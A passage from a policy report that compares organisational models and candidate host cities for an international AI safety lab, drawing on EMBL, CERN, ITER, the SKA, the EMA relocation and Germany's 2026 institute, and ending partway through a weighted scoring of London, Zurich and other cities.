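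| Canadian AI institutes | Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto | Each institute's board | Mostly universities |
| UK AI Security Institute | London and other British cities; San Francisco uncertain | The British government | The British government |

### EMBL and the SKA Observatory

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) is an intergovernmental organisation with nearly 30 member states and about 1,800 staff. Its main laboratory and central administration are in Heidelberg. Researchers at its Hamburg and Grenoble branches study the structure of molecules, and the branches are there because other organisations run powerful X-ray and neutron sources next door. The branch in Hinxton, near Cambridge, is the European Bioinformatics Institute, which maintains biological databases for scientists everywhere. Researchers in Rome study epigenetics and neurobiology, and those in Barcelona study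 how tissues form.

This division lets a group in Rome do most of its work without waiting for anyone in Barcelona. One director-general runs all six sites, and doctoral students from every site start with a joint course in Heidelberg. Most scientists can stay for no more than nine years, so they take what they learned back to the member states. The limit also lets EMBL change a branch's direction as people leave. This would be useful for an AI lab, since a topic that justified a branch in 2027 might be obsolete by 2032.

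EMBL's bioinformatics institute, one of its branches, faced a financial crisis in 1999 after the European Commission stopped funding its databases. It has since grown to nearly half of EMBL's staff. A safety lab's branch could face the same problem if it maintained testing software that other institutions relied on, because research grants usually pay for new work. The lab should fund such services from its core budget.

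The SKA Observatory has its headquarters at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester. It is building 197 radio dishes in South Africa and 131,072 small antennas in Western Australia, both in remote areas with little radio interference. The two countries had competed to host the project. National partners in each country employ many of the people who work on the telescopes. In 2015 the project shelved a third instrument, planned for Australia, to stay within a cost limit.

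The Square Kilometre Array (SKA) has its headquarters in England but had to put its telescopes far away, because England has too much radio interference. An AI lab can separate its computers from its staff even more easily, since researchers already use them over the internet. But the SKA is a poor guide to splitting up a research team, because the astronomers who will use its data mostly work for other institutions.

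### University networks in Europe and Canada

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, began in 2018 as a group of machine-learning researchers who worried that Europe was losing its best people. They wanted a new institution with several large sites, modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). No group of governments offered to pay for it, so they started with units hosted by universities. To host one of the first units, a university had to find about €1.5 million a year for five years. Zurich, Paris and London all have units.

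The ELLIS network's main shared activities are workshops and a doctoral programme. Each student has supervisors in two countries and normally spends at least six months with the second. This arrangement costs little and builds personal ties that make later remote collaboration easier. But ELLIS cannot tell a professor in Paris to drop a project and join one in Zurich.

ELLIS later added institutes in Tübingen and Finland that hire researchers directly. A private foundation promised the Tübingen institute €100 million over ten years. The founders of ELLIS had wanted institutes from the start, but universities were willing to pay for a network years before anyone paid for an institute. The late arrival of the institutes is therefore better evidence about funding than about whether a network can manage without them.

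Canada's national AI strategy began in 2017 with C$125 million for CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto. CIFAR works with three separate non-profit institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Much of the federal money pays for research chairs, held mostly by professors at nearby universities. Each institute also raises money from its province and from companies. When Ontario cut its support for Vector in 2019, Mila could still seek money from Quebec, and Amii from Alberta.

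The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government set up in 2024, runs part of its research programme through CIFAR, so it can pay for safety research in all three cities without asking anyone to move. An international lab could fund open research in the same way and start within months. It would struggle to do confidential work this way, because the professors answer to universities, which have their own rules on security and publication.

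### The British institute's office in San Francisco

The British government has tried a hub with an overseas branch, which is close to what an international lab might want. On 20 May 2024 it announced that its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), would open an office in San Francisco that summer, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*. The London office had just over 30 technical staff at the time. In San Francisco, a research director would lead a new technical team, which would draw on Bay Area talent and engage with the largest AI companies (UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*). Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* adds that the office was also meant to strengthen ties with the American safety institute.

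The office's current status is unclear. In November 2026 AISI's *Careers* page offered jobs in London or in government offices in six other British cities, but not in San Francisco. This suggests that the branch has not become a major place to recruit, though it doesn't prove the office has closed, because AISI had no technical vacancies anywhere then.

Security vetting could make a San Francisco branch hard to run. According to the same page, some jobs require British vetting. The two lower levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Someone who had always lived in California would therefore be unlikely to qualify for the most sensitive work. Pay would be another obstacle, since AISI's salaries are far below those of San Francisco's AI companies. Before opening a branch there, an international lab should agree on a clearance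 that does not depend on living in the host country and allow pay to vary by location.

AISI has done well from London. The leader of its red team is an American who turned down the chance of a technology job in San Francisco. AISI also evidently didn't need an office near Anthropic to get access to the company's Mythos model. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published findings six days later (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)).

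AISI could lose that access, though, because it cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The Star reports that AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. A branch in San Francisco might help maintain the companies' goodwill, since people who meet regularly find it easier to resolve disagreements, but only a law or a contract could give the lab a right to the information.

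### The dispute in Europe

Europeans have debated the same choice since at least 2024, mostly for institutions that would build AI or help scientists use it. Their arguments apply only partly to a safety lab.

The most detailed proposal for a central site comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In 2024 the Centre proposed a European institution with a single "talent hub" and between one and five separate computing sites. Together these sites would hold about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. The whole project would cost about €31.5 billion over three years, of which 3,000 staff would account for

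3,000 × €500,000 × 3 = €4.5 billion,

or 14 percent. Researchers need a lively city with good transport links and other AI employers, while data centres need land, reliable clean power and fast internet connections. The Centre notes that American companies already keep the two apart, with their researchers in California and many of their data centres in Arizona. It limits the number of computing sites because chips that train a model together have to exchange data very quickly, so scattering them across every member state would waste much of their power.

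A safety lab would need far fewer chips, so one computing site, perhaps with a backup, should be enough. The single hub for people is therefore the more important part of the design. The Centre argues that Europe has to gather what AI talent it can in one place, because that talent is scarce and heavily concentrated, with 55 percent of the top people in the United States and Britain. It accepts that a decentralised institution would be open to more people and have more diverse opinions, but thinks such an institution would lose the competition for staff.

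Scarcity can also be a reason not to rely on a single hub. If most of the people a lab wants live in two countries and many of them won't move, an office where they live may be the only way to hire them. The Centre's argument works best for researchers who are willing to move and want to be near one another.

*The European Commission is playing with words* (early 2026), by Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, calls for one pan-European research centre founded by treaty. Hoos and Irgens lead CAIRNE, the European research network formerly called CLAIRE. They give six reasons for CERN's success. It has a treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, a council with both scientific and political delegates, and stable public money. It is also physically concentrated, which creates a critical mass of people and equipment, and it sends visiting scientists home with new knowledge. They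 accuse the Commission of diluting the term "CERN for AI", which it has applied to data centres and research grants. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) traces their argument to a December 2025 CAIRNE report.

CERN is weaker evidence for concentrating people in one place than it looks. Its sites are close together because its experiments share one machine that can't be split between cities. Most of the physicists who work on those experiments are employed by universities elsewhere and visit Geneva when needed. A safety lab has no machine that requires everyone to be in one place, so the case for a single site has to rest on security and the value of working together in person.

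The European Commission's plans have leaned towards a network. The Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) describes the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) as a "virtual European institute". A secretariat would coordinate networks that link researchers in particular fields, including a network of "Frontier AI Labs". The pilot has €108 million, and the Centre's proposal would cost almost 300 times as much. A Commission official told a conference in Copenhagen that RAISE would not create a new physical institute, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025).

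RAISE has kept that form since. In October 2026 it opened an online gateway where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). It also began collecting pledges of in-kind support, including early ones from Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026)).

The Commission's scientific advisers make the best case for a distributed institute. In *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024) reply to Hoos's remark that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". They worry that a focal point would draw the best people away from their universities and companies, so that governments would need other policies to compensate. They also want researchers in every discipline to have fair access to computing power.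 They cite the Alan Turing Institute as a warning against centralisation, because a review panel called its governance structure "a hindrance" for not representing the whole research community.

The Turing example offers limited guidance on how to organise a safety lab. The panel objected to who governed the institute, and other universities could have joined the board without any staff relocating. Access for all disciplines also matters less to a safety lab, which would not provide computing power to biologists and historians. The concern about drawing researchers away from universities is more serious, because dedicated safety researchers are so scarce that a new hub could easily empty smaller groups that do good work where they are.

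*A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), by CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL, proposes something in between. A central council would set the direction for a limited number of research centres, some of them inside existing organisations. The four European laboratories, which would be obvious hosts, argue that this would be quick because it uses people and relationships that already exist. But existing institutions don't guarantee speed. Science|Business reports that RAISE projects might not start until 2028 or 2029 because the money has to pass through the EU's ordinary research programme.

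Governments also like networks because some of their contribution can be spent at home, a political reason that supporters mention less often. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* described the EU project in 2025 as a set of hubs that would distribute resources among member states and private partners. The Centre for Future Generations thinks such compromises have left Europe with many AI projects too small to compete.

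The Centre for Future Generations has moved towards a mixed model. Its *Building CERN for AI* combines teams at a central site with outside projects whose directors can quickly fund researchers elsewhere. The plan keeps some teams in-house because the Centre considers close collaboration essential for security and the fast exchange of ideas. The Centre proposed the same structure for RAISE in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*. When the Commission chose a network instead, the Centre objected in *The RAISE trilemma* that a network could not manage large training runs, which need rapid iteration and concentrated effort.

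A safety lab could adopt this mixture on a smaller scale. Evaluating an unreleased model in the week before its launch requires constant discussion and secrecy, so the team belongs at one site. A two-year study of how open models represent concepts could go to whichever university group is best at it. Neither side of the European dispute has given a good reason to organise both kinds of work in the same way.

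### What founders have to decide

Founders who want more than one site need rules for the following, preferably before any government has been promised a branch.

| Choice | A workable rule | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting computing | Put it wherever power and security are good, at one or two sites | Choosing a city for its electricity instead of its researchers |
| Splitting topics | Give each branch whole topics and let its head run them | Daily decisions that wait for another time zone |
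| Splitting administration | Keep legal work, finance and security rules at the main site | Branches that drift into separate institutes |
| Smallest branch | About 15 researchers, in at least three teams | A branch that collapses when a few people leave |
| Hiring | Branches choose candidates, and a panel from the whole lab approves them | Uneven standards, and branches that bid against each other |
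| Confidential models | Keep the weights at one guarded site | More places to steal from, and accidental exports |
| Meetings | Start new staff at the main site and gather everyone three times a year | Branch staff who only carry out other people's ideas |

The minimum of 15 researchers per branch is a judgement call. EMBL's smaller branches have roughly half a dozen research groups each, compared with three teams here. If a branch needs a manager and two people for security and administration, those three make up a third of the staff when there are six researchers, but only a sixth when there are 15. Having three teams also lets a researcher whose project ends join another team without moving to another country.

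A minimum branch size would also protect the lab from pressure to give every member state a branch. If a lab of 200 researchers kept half of them at the main site and split the rest among 12 member states, each branch would have about eight people. Members that want a local presence could instead host a conference, a doctoral programme or a data centre. The founders should also set a date for reviewing each branch, since closing one is much harder if nobody has discussed the possibility before.

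If the lab is not the legal employer, a branch inside a university or run by a national partner may have to use that institution's contracts and pay scales. The agreement with that institution should give the lab's director a say in appointments and the right to remove someone from a project. Without these powers, the lab would have no more control over its branches than ELLIS has over its units.

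Confidential models are the hardest to fit into a lab with branches, because each site that holds a copy adds to the risk of losing one. If each site had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one of five independent sites would do so is almost 10 percent. The Centre for Future Generations suggests two levels of security, using a scale from the American think tank RAND. Open research would need protection only against amateurs and opportunists. Sensitive models would need protection against criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and ideally against most operations by capable states.

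Staff at a branch could query a model held at the guarded main site if the company and export rules allowed it, but anyone who wanted to study the internals of secret models would have to work at the main site. The lab should tell candidates this before they accept a job at a branch.

Regular meetings are cheap by comparison. Bringing 50 branch staff to the main site three times a year, at £2,500 a trip, would cost £375,000, just over half a percent of a £66 million budget like AISI's. Visas may be a bigger difficulty. Foreign researchers in San Francisco may hesitate to leave if they need a new American visa to return, and some of their colleagues elsewhere could not get a visa to visit them. A lab with a branch there would need to alternate its meetings between countries, and a few people would still have to join each one by video.

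## How host cities have been chosen for international science institutions

Governments have usually chosen the site of an international science institution by bargaining, after experts had found that several places were suitable. The governments that lost often got something in return, such as staff posts, contracts or part of the project. The contest for the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was the only one of the five below in which governments knew how many staff would move with the institution to each city.

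| Institution and year of choice | Final bidders | Time taken | Who chose | What the losers got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1952 | Geneva, Arnhem, Copenhagen, Longjumeau | 5 months from the call for bids | Provisional council, unanimously | Copenhagen kept theoretical physics for a few years |
| ITER, 2005 | Cadarache, Rokkasho | 4 years from the first offer of a site | Six parties, unanimously | Extra posts and contracts for Japan, and fusion projects there |
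| SKA telescope, 2012 | Southern Africa, Australia with New Zealand | About 9 years of work on the bids | Five members that had not bid, by majority | Each side got part of the telescope |
| EMA, 2017 | 16 cities | 5 months from agreement on the rules | 27 governments, then a draw | Nothing |
| German AI safety institute, 2026 | Berlin, Munich, Saarbrücken and others | 12 weeks from the decision to found it | Federal government | A chance to bid for the second phase |

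### CERN: four adequate sites

CERN's provisional council invited bids in May 1952, due by the end of July, according to CERN's *Early beginnings*. Four governments offered sites: Geneva, Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands, and Longjumeau near Paris. Kowarski (1961), who led the planning group, writes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* that the group compared the sites using local authorities' answers to a standard questionnaire.

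The council met in Amsterdam that October. After a day of presentations, everyone agreed that all four sites met the technical requirements, according to *CERN* (2024), a short history by Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics. The delegates then had to choose on other grounds.

Copenhagen was the strongest candidate for CERN on talent because Niels Bohr's institute there was a world centre of theoretical physics. Some experts had proposed building the new lab around an existing centre like it. But delegates thought the city cold and remote, the British decided it was too close to Russia, and a lab there looked too much like Bohr's own domain. An AI safety lab located in Montreal to be near Yoshua Bengio might likewise look too much like his.

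France dropped out next, mainly because many countries wanted a smaller and less dominant host. Britain, Germany and the northern countries favoured Arnhem, while Italy and France supported Geneva. The Dutch delegate, Jan Hendrik Bannier, recalled 30 years later that the French would have walked out if the fight had gone on much longer, which might have endangered the project. The Dutch withdrew, and the minutes record a unanimous decision for Geneva.

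Denmark had withdrawn its bid on condition that Copenhagen become a European centre for theory. Kowarski reports that the council kept all theoretical work there until Geneva had its essential buildings and first equipment. The council expected this to take three years.

CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice of Geneva to its central location, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organisations already in the city. These reasons have little to do with physicists, who came because CERN had machines they could not use at home. A safety lab could expect to draw researchers this way only if it offered something comparable, such as access to models they couldn't study elsewhere.

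Geneva's voters could still have stopped the lab. The local communist party collected 7,634 signatures against it, partly because the Soviet Union was not involved, according to Genève internationale's *CERN*. William Rappard, who had helped bring the League of Nations to Geneva, thought the lab was too great a risk to Swiss neutrality. Other opponents feared it would make the city a bombing target. Supporters replied that the research had no military purpose and that central Zurich already had small accelerators, according to Ville de Meyrin, the municipality where CERN was to build.

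In June 1953 the canton of Geneva voted for CERN by 16,539 to 7,332, or 69 percent. Opponents had collected more signatures than they won votes. Research on dangerous AI models could provoke a similar campaign, so founders who choose Geneva or Zurich should leave time for a vote.

### ITER: what unanimity cost

Canadian industrialists and academics made the first offer of a site for ITER in April 2001, proposing a place near Toronto. Japan offered Rokkasho, in the north of its main island, in 2002. Europe had two candidates, Cadarache in France and Vandellòs in Spain. In November 2003 the EU's research ministers unanimously chose Cadarache, and Spain got the agency that manages Europe's contributions to ITER. The Canadians withdrew a month later, according to ITER's *28 June 2005*.

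The six ITER parties split three against three over where to build it. China and Russia supported the EU's site, Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States supported Japan's, Rokkasho, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). Ministers meeting near Washington in December 2003 declared both sites excellent and asked for further evaluation, which apparently changed nobody's mind. Critics of Cadarache pointed to the risk of earthquakes and to the roughly 100 km between the site and the port where large components would arrive.

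Each side tried to win over one of the other's supporters. But according to ITER's history of the decision, a four-to-two vote was not what the project needed. A government that lost could have refused to pay its share. In November 2004 the EU suggested that it might build the reactor with only China and Russia. This was partly a threat, and it seems to have made both sides more willing to settle. In April 2005 the European and Japanese ministers said they were doing everything possible to reach a decision before a G8 summit in July. All six parties agreed on Cadarache on 28 June, 18 months after the meeting near Washington.

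The EU and Japan had already worked out what the loser would receive, without saying which of them it would be. The ITER parties' *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005) sets out the terms. The host would pay half the construction cost and each of the other five parties a tenth:

50% + 5 × 10% = 100%.

In return for paying a tenth of the cost, Japan could supply 20 percent of the components and 20 percent of the staff. The EU would supply only 40 percent of the staff, though it paid half the cost. The EU and Japan would also each spend €339 million on fusion projects in Japan. Some council meetings would take place in Japan, and the voting rules would prevent the host from dominating the council. If countries later built a demonstration power plant together, the EU would support Japan's bid to host it.

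The EU promised to support "a suitably qualified candidate" from Japan as ITER's director-general, but did not give Japan the right to name one. After interviews with all the parties, the negotiators still unanimously accepted Japan's nominee, Kaname Ikeda, its ambassador to Croatia, according to the ITER parties' *Common Message from the 5th Preparatory Meeting for ITER Decision Making* (2005).

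Settling the compensation before choosing the site was sensible because neither side knew whether it would give or receive it. But a safety lab has less to offer the losing country. ITER could offer Japanese companies contracts for large and complicated components, whereas a safety lab spends most of its money on salaries and on computing from a handful of suppliers. Its founders would therefore be tempted to offer posts instead. In a lab of 200 people, a share like Japan's would reserve 40 jobs for one country, even if that country didn't have 40 of the best candidates.

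### The SKA telescope: an expert ranking and a split

The SKA project used expert assessment more extensively than CERN or ITER did. In 2006 it eliminated sites in China and South America from its four candidates, leaving South Africa, with several African partners, and Australia, with New Zealand.

The SKA Site Advisory Committee (2012), a panel of 12 voting experts, scored the two candidate sites for the telescope on 13 factors with set weights and compared their costs and plans for construction. It unanimously recommended southern Africa but noted that either site could host the telescope. The margin seems to have been small, as Scientific American's *South Africa Wins Panel's Backing to Host Square Kilometer Array Scope* reported the recommendation as a close call.

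IOL's *SKA* reports that Australia and New Zealand were ahead on all six social, economic and political factors. Southern Africa made up for this with a better layout for the dishes and cheaper, more reliable plans for electricity, which IOL describes as critical to the panel's decision. The scores were so close that giving the political factors somewhat more weight might have put Australia first.

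The members received the recommendation in February 2012. They met in April but announced no decision, Physics World reported. A working group then looked at how the project could use both sites. On 25 May, the five members that had not bid (Canada, China, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK) voted by majority to split the telescope, according to Physics World. Southern Africa got most of the dishes, while Australia got the low-frequency antennas and some dishes.

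Splitting the telescope made it more expensive, according to the Mail & Guardian. The members justified the split on the grounds that both countries had already built smaller telescopes, which the SKA could incorporate. They argued, in a statement published by ASTRON (2012), the Dutch institute for radio astronomy, that this would produce more science and make the most of both investments. Nobody had expected these telescopes to influence the choice when the final contest began in 2006. South Africa's science minister, Pandor, gave a more political explanation in *Square Kilometre Array site decision*, saying that the experts had preferred Africa by consensus and that the members had divided the project to be inclusive.

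A government that builds a data centre or expands its national AI institute before the contest to host a safety lab starts will be hard to reject outright, even if experts rank its city second. But splitting the lab to satisfy two bidders would do more harm than splitting a telescope, because the lab's researchers may need to work together.

### The European Medicines Agency: a staff survey and a draw

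The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, had to leave London because of Brexit. It had about 900 staff, many of them specialists it could not quickly replace. In the summer of 2017, nineteen cities applied to host it, and three withdrew before the vote.

The 27 remaining EU governments had agreed on six criteria. The first four were whether a building would be ready in time, how easily people could travel to the city, whether it had suitable schools, and whether partners could find work and families could get health care. The other two were continuity of the agency's work and a fair spread of agencies across the EU. The European Commission assessed the bids but did not rank them, so governments could weigh the criteria as they liked.

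EMA had meanwhile asked its staff where they would be willing to move. About 81 percent were likely to go to Amsterdam, the most popular choice, but less than 30 percent were likely to go to some other cities. On a staff of 900, the difference between 81 and 30 percent is about 460 people. EMA warned that it could not function if it lost as many people as it expected to lose by moving to those least popular cities.

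The governments voted in Brussels on 20 November 2017. In the first round, each gave three points to its favourite city, two to its second choice and one to its third. Milan, Amsterdam and Copenhagen reached the second round, where Copenhagen dropped out. Milan and Amsterdam then tied at 13 votes each, because Slovakia abstained. Under the rules agreed beforehand, the chair drew lots, and Amsterdam won. Italy and the city of Milan went to the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2022.

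All three cities in the second round were among the five most popular with staff, though the other two, Barcelona and Vienna, went out in the first round. This doesn't prove the survey influenced the vote, since ministers may like cities with good airports and schools for the same reasons as staff do. But the survey made it hard for a government to argue that EMA would work equally well anywhere. It also limited the damage a random draw could do, because both finalists would have kept most of the staff.

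The survey overestimated how many people would move. By August 2018 EMA expected to lose about 30 percent of its staff, rather than the 19 percent the survey implied. One reason was that Dutch employment rules made it hard to keep some people on temporary contracts.

### Germany's AI safety institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. The decision followed a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against the country's financial system, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). The government did not say at first where the institute would go, and several places began to campaign to host it.

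The state of Saarland wanted the institute in Saarbrücken. Its bid was based on a cluster of research institutions, including the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the CISPA centre for information security and two Max Planck institutes. Several of them signed a letter of support. The state's minister-president, Anke Rehlinger, offered money, which might include paying the institute's rent for a time. Pralle and colleagues report that the Christian Democrats, who are in opposition in the state parliament but lead the federal government, also backed the bid.

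Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the federal parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Bonn would have put the institute in the same city as the two agencies that were to supply its first staff, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency.

On 31 August the German government announced that the institute would start in Berlin. It had reportedly wanted the institute close to its own work. The Chancellery and the ministries for digital affairs and the interior, which would use the institute's advice, all took part in the decision. The government seems to have held no formal contest. Pralle and colleagues describe lobbying by states and politicians, but no call for bids, common questionnaire or ranking.

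They still think the choice was right for this institute. Its main job will be to advise the government, sometimes at short notice and with classified material. Germany moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons. Berlin also has one of the country's largest groups of AI companies, and recruiting may be easier there than in the alternatives.

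Public discussion of what the institute needed emphasised talent. The digital minister wanted "top expertise from world-class experts", and Bitkom said that the institute could succeed only if it attracted leading people from abroad. But the reported reason for choosing Berlin was access to ministries. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many suitable researchers each city had or how many would move there. Recruitment may well have favoured Berlin anyway, but the government didn't show that it had checked.

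Saarland's offer of free rent deserves less attention than it got. If office space costs £8,400 a year per person, the offer would save a lab of 200 people £1.68 million a year, about 2.5 percent of a £66 million budget like that of Britain's institute. A temporary saving of this size could not make up for choosing a city where the lab struggled to fill important posts.

The losing bidders have one more chance, because the government has chosen a site only for the first phase. The site for the second phase, when the institute will grow and cover more subjects, is still open. Saarland's economy minister complained that he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, based strictly on substantive criteria, and said the state would try again.

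Leaving the second phase open made the choice of Berlin less contentious at first. It also required little money in the short run, because the institute began as a "virtual" body made up of people from existing agencies and did not need a large building. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), published on why.berlin, a site that promotes the city's economy, already presents the institute as a welcome addition to the local tech scene. But each person the institute hires in Berlin will make a later move harder. By the time the government compares sites for the second phase, many staff may have children in Berlin schools, which would put Saarbrücken at a disadvantage.

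Germany's choice of Berlin is the closest precedent for a safety lab in subject and date, but the main reason for it doesn't apply to an international lab. Such a lab would have many governments to advise, and being next to one country's ministries could make the others trust it less. The officials choosing the site could easily favour a place that suits them again. Diplomats might prefer Geneva because they already have missions there, even if researchers would rather live in Zurich or London.

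### Keeping talent in the decision

Talent can stop affecting the choice of site if the organisers ask only whether each place is adequate. All six candidate cities for a safety lab would pass that test because they have good universities and international airports, but only the Bay Area and London have many dedicated safety researchers. The founders could prevent this by scoring the supply of researchers and the ease of admitting foreigners. They would also need to publish the weights before any government bids, because otherwise each government will argue for the weights that suit its own city.

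Publishing the weights cannot stop members from ignoring the result, as the SKA's members partly did. The founders could make ignoring it more embarrassing by agreeing to publish the experts' full scores before the vote and to explain in writing any decision that departs from them. In the SKA's case, South African politicians could at least point to a unanimous expert recommendation, and their country kept a large part of the telescope.

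A new lab has no staff to survey, but its founders can ask the people they hope to recruit. Dedicated safety organisations have so few technical staff that the founders could write to all of them, and to a sample of other machine-learning researchers. It would be better to describe a particular job, including the salary and a partner's right to work, and ask whether they would take it in each city, because general questions about favourite cities would mostly show where people already live. The founders should also expect fewer people to move than say they will, as happened even with EMA's staff, who already had jobs there.

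A deadline mostly speeds up the decision. The approaching G8 summit seems to have pushed the ITER parties to settle, but governments in a hurry may pick the city that offends nobody. A deadline protects the lab's ability to recruit talent only if there is a sensible fallback when governments miss it. The fallback could be to choose the city with the highest expert score, but the country in first place could then refuse every compromise and wait. Drawing lots between the top two gives neither a sure gain from stalling, and does little harm if both have already met a high standard on recruitment.

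Drawing lots was safer for the European Medicines Agency (EMA) than it would be for a new lab. The EU's budget helps fund the agency whichever city hosts it, so Italy could not withdraw its share because Milan had lost. A government that lost the draw for a safety lab could decline to join. The founders would need every finalist to promise its contribution before the draw, and would probably also have to agree on compensation by then.

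Compensation for the runner-up should not include research posts or the directorship. The founders could instead offer it some of the council's meetings, a doctoral programme, an annual conference or the backup computing site. If a large contributor insists on jobs, administrative posts would do less damage than reserved places on a research team.

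## A worked comparison of the candidate cities and staffing models

On the assumptions below, London ranks first for a lab of allied states that tests confidential company models. Zurich ranks first for a lab that has China as a member and publishes its work. London stays first under most single changes to the assumptions, but Zurich loses its lead if cost is given slightly more weight.

This section uses multi-criteria decision analysis, which compares options that differ in ways no single unit can measure. Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues (2009) explain the method for British officials in *Multi-criteria analysis*.

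Suppose the allied lab's members are the United States, Britain, France, Canada and a few of their partners. It keeps the weights of unreleased models in a guarded building and needs experienced safety researchers from the start. The United States also belongs to the lab with China, which studies open models and publishes everything, so it has time to hire machine-learning researchers and train them in safety.

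### Excluding sites

Some faults are so serious that no strength elsewhere can make up for them. Dodgson and colleagues recommend rejecting such options before scoring anything.

The allied lab needs a site where it can employ nationals of all its member countries long term and install its own advanced chips without an American licence. Singapore doesn't qualify, because the chips would need a licence there. The Bay Area meets both requirements for now, because courts have blocked the $100,000 visa payment.

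A lab that includes China needs a host country other than the United States or China that admits employees and visiting fellows from both. This rules out the Bay Area. Requiring a host outside NATO would also exclude London, Paris and Montreal. These three cities stay in the comparison, with low political scores, to show how far behind they are.

### Estimating reachable staff

The number of people a lab could hire in its first recruitment round is roughly

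reachable staff = local researchers × share who would switch + researchers elsewhere × share who would move × share who could start in time

The last share includes people who need no visa.

For the allied lab, the pool is the 600 technical safety staff in the 2025 count. We assume that 20 percent of those already living in the city would switch to the lab and 4 percent of the others would move there. For the lab with China, we assume a pool of 3,000 people outside China who have recently been first authors at NeurIPS. (The six host countries had about 2,600 in 2025.) We assume that half of each country's first authors live in the candidate city, except in Singapore, where all of them do. Because most of these people don't work on safety, we assume that only 5 percent of those in the city would switch and 1 percent of the others would move. We leave out researchers in China because Beijing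 limits who can leave, and this omission lowers every city's total by a similar amount.

| Lab and city | Local researchers | Researchers elsewhere | Could start in time (assumed) | Reachable staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied: San Francisco Bay Area | 260 | 340 | 50% | 59 |
| Allied: London | 120 | 480 | 90% | 41 |
| Allied: Paris | 0 | 600 | 90% | 22 |
| Allied: Montreal | 10 | 590 | 80% | 21 |
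| Allied: Zurich | 3 | 597 | 80% | 20 |
| With China: Singapore | 157 | 2,843 | 90% | 33 |
| With China: Zurich | 65 | 2,935 | 90% | 30 |
| With China: Paris | 52 | 2,948 | 90% | 29 |
| With China: London | 115 | 2,885 | 80% | 29 |
| With China: Montreal | 70 | 2,930 | 80% | 27 |

Zurich's share is higher for the lab with China because that lab would probably have special legal status. London's share is lower because of UK security checks on Chinese researchers.

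Local talent matters a great deal to the allied lab, since almost two-thirds of the specialists live in two places. It hardly matters to the lab with China, because most of its recruits would have to move wherever the lab was. Neither lab could fill 200 posts in one hiring round, so both would need several years or a large training programme.

The share who would move is the weakest of these guesses. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study of AI workers by the Berlin think tank Interface, reports that the share of American workers who switched to a job abroad reached nearly 6 percent in 2025. This is presumably a share of people who changed jobs, not of all workers. If 20 percent of specialists would take a job at the lab and 6 percent of job changes cross a border, about 1.2 percent would move. AI researchers are more mobile than most workers, but the guess of 4 percent may still be too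 high.

### Scoring the cities

Each city gets a score from 0 to 100 on five criteria, and its total is

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

where each s is a score and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 100 percent.

The talent score is based on the number of reachable staff, and 60 people earn 100 points for the allied lab, while 40 do for the lab with China. The cost score is based on how many researchers £66 million would employ at local salaries, from 0 points for 200 people to 100 points for 700. Entry covers life after arrival, such as a partner's right to work and the chance to settle. Legal status is how readily the host grants privileges and immunities, and political acceptability is how willing the members and the AI companies would be to use a lab there. The scores for entry, legal status and political acceptability are assumptions, and so are all the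 weights. The two labs have the same weights, except that those for talent and political acceptability are swapped.

| Lab and city | Talent | Entry | Cost | Legal status | Political acceptability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied lab: weights | 40% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 100% |
| London | 69 | 90 | 57 | 60 | 85 | 73 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 98 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 60 | 64 |
| Montreal | 35 | 75 | 96 | 60 | 75 | 59 |
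| Paris | 36 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 55 |
| Zurich | 33 | 65 | 15 | 95 | 60 | 50 |
| Lab with China: weights | 25% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 100% |
| Zurich | 74 | 65 | 15 | 95 | 80 | 73 |
| Singapore | 84 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| Montreal | 67 | 75 | 96 | 60 | 30 | 55 |
| London | 72 | 90 | 57 | 60 | 30 | 54 |
| Paris | 73 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 52 |

The Bay Area scores lower than London despite having more talent, because its visas are uncertain and the other members may not want both the lab and the companies it tests under one government. The zero points are arbitrary, so only the differences between totals are meaningful, and a city with 60 points isn't twice as good as one with 30.

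### What would change the order

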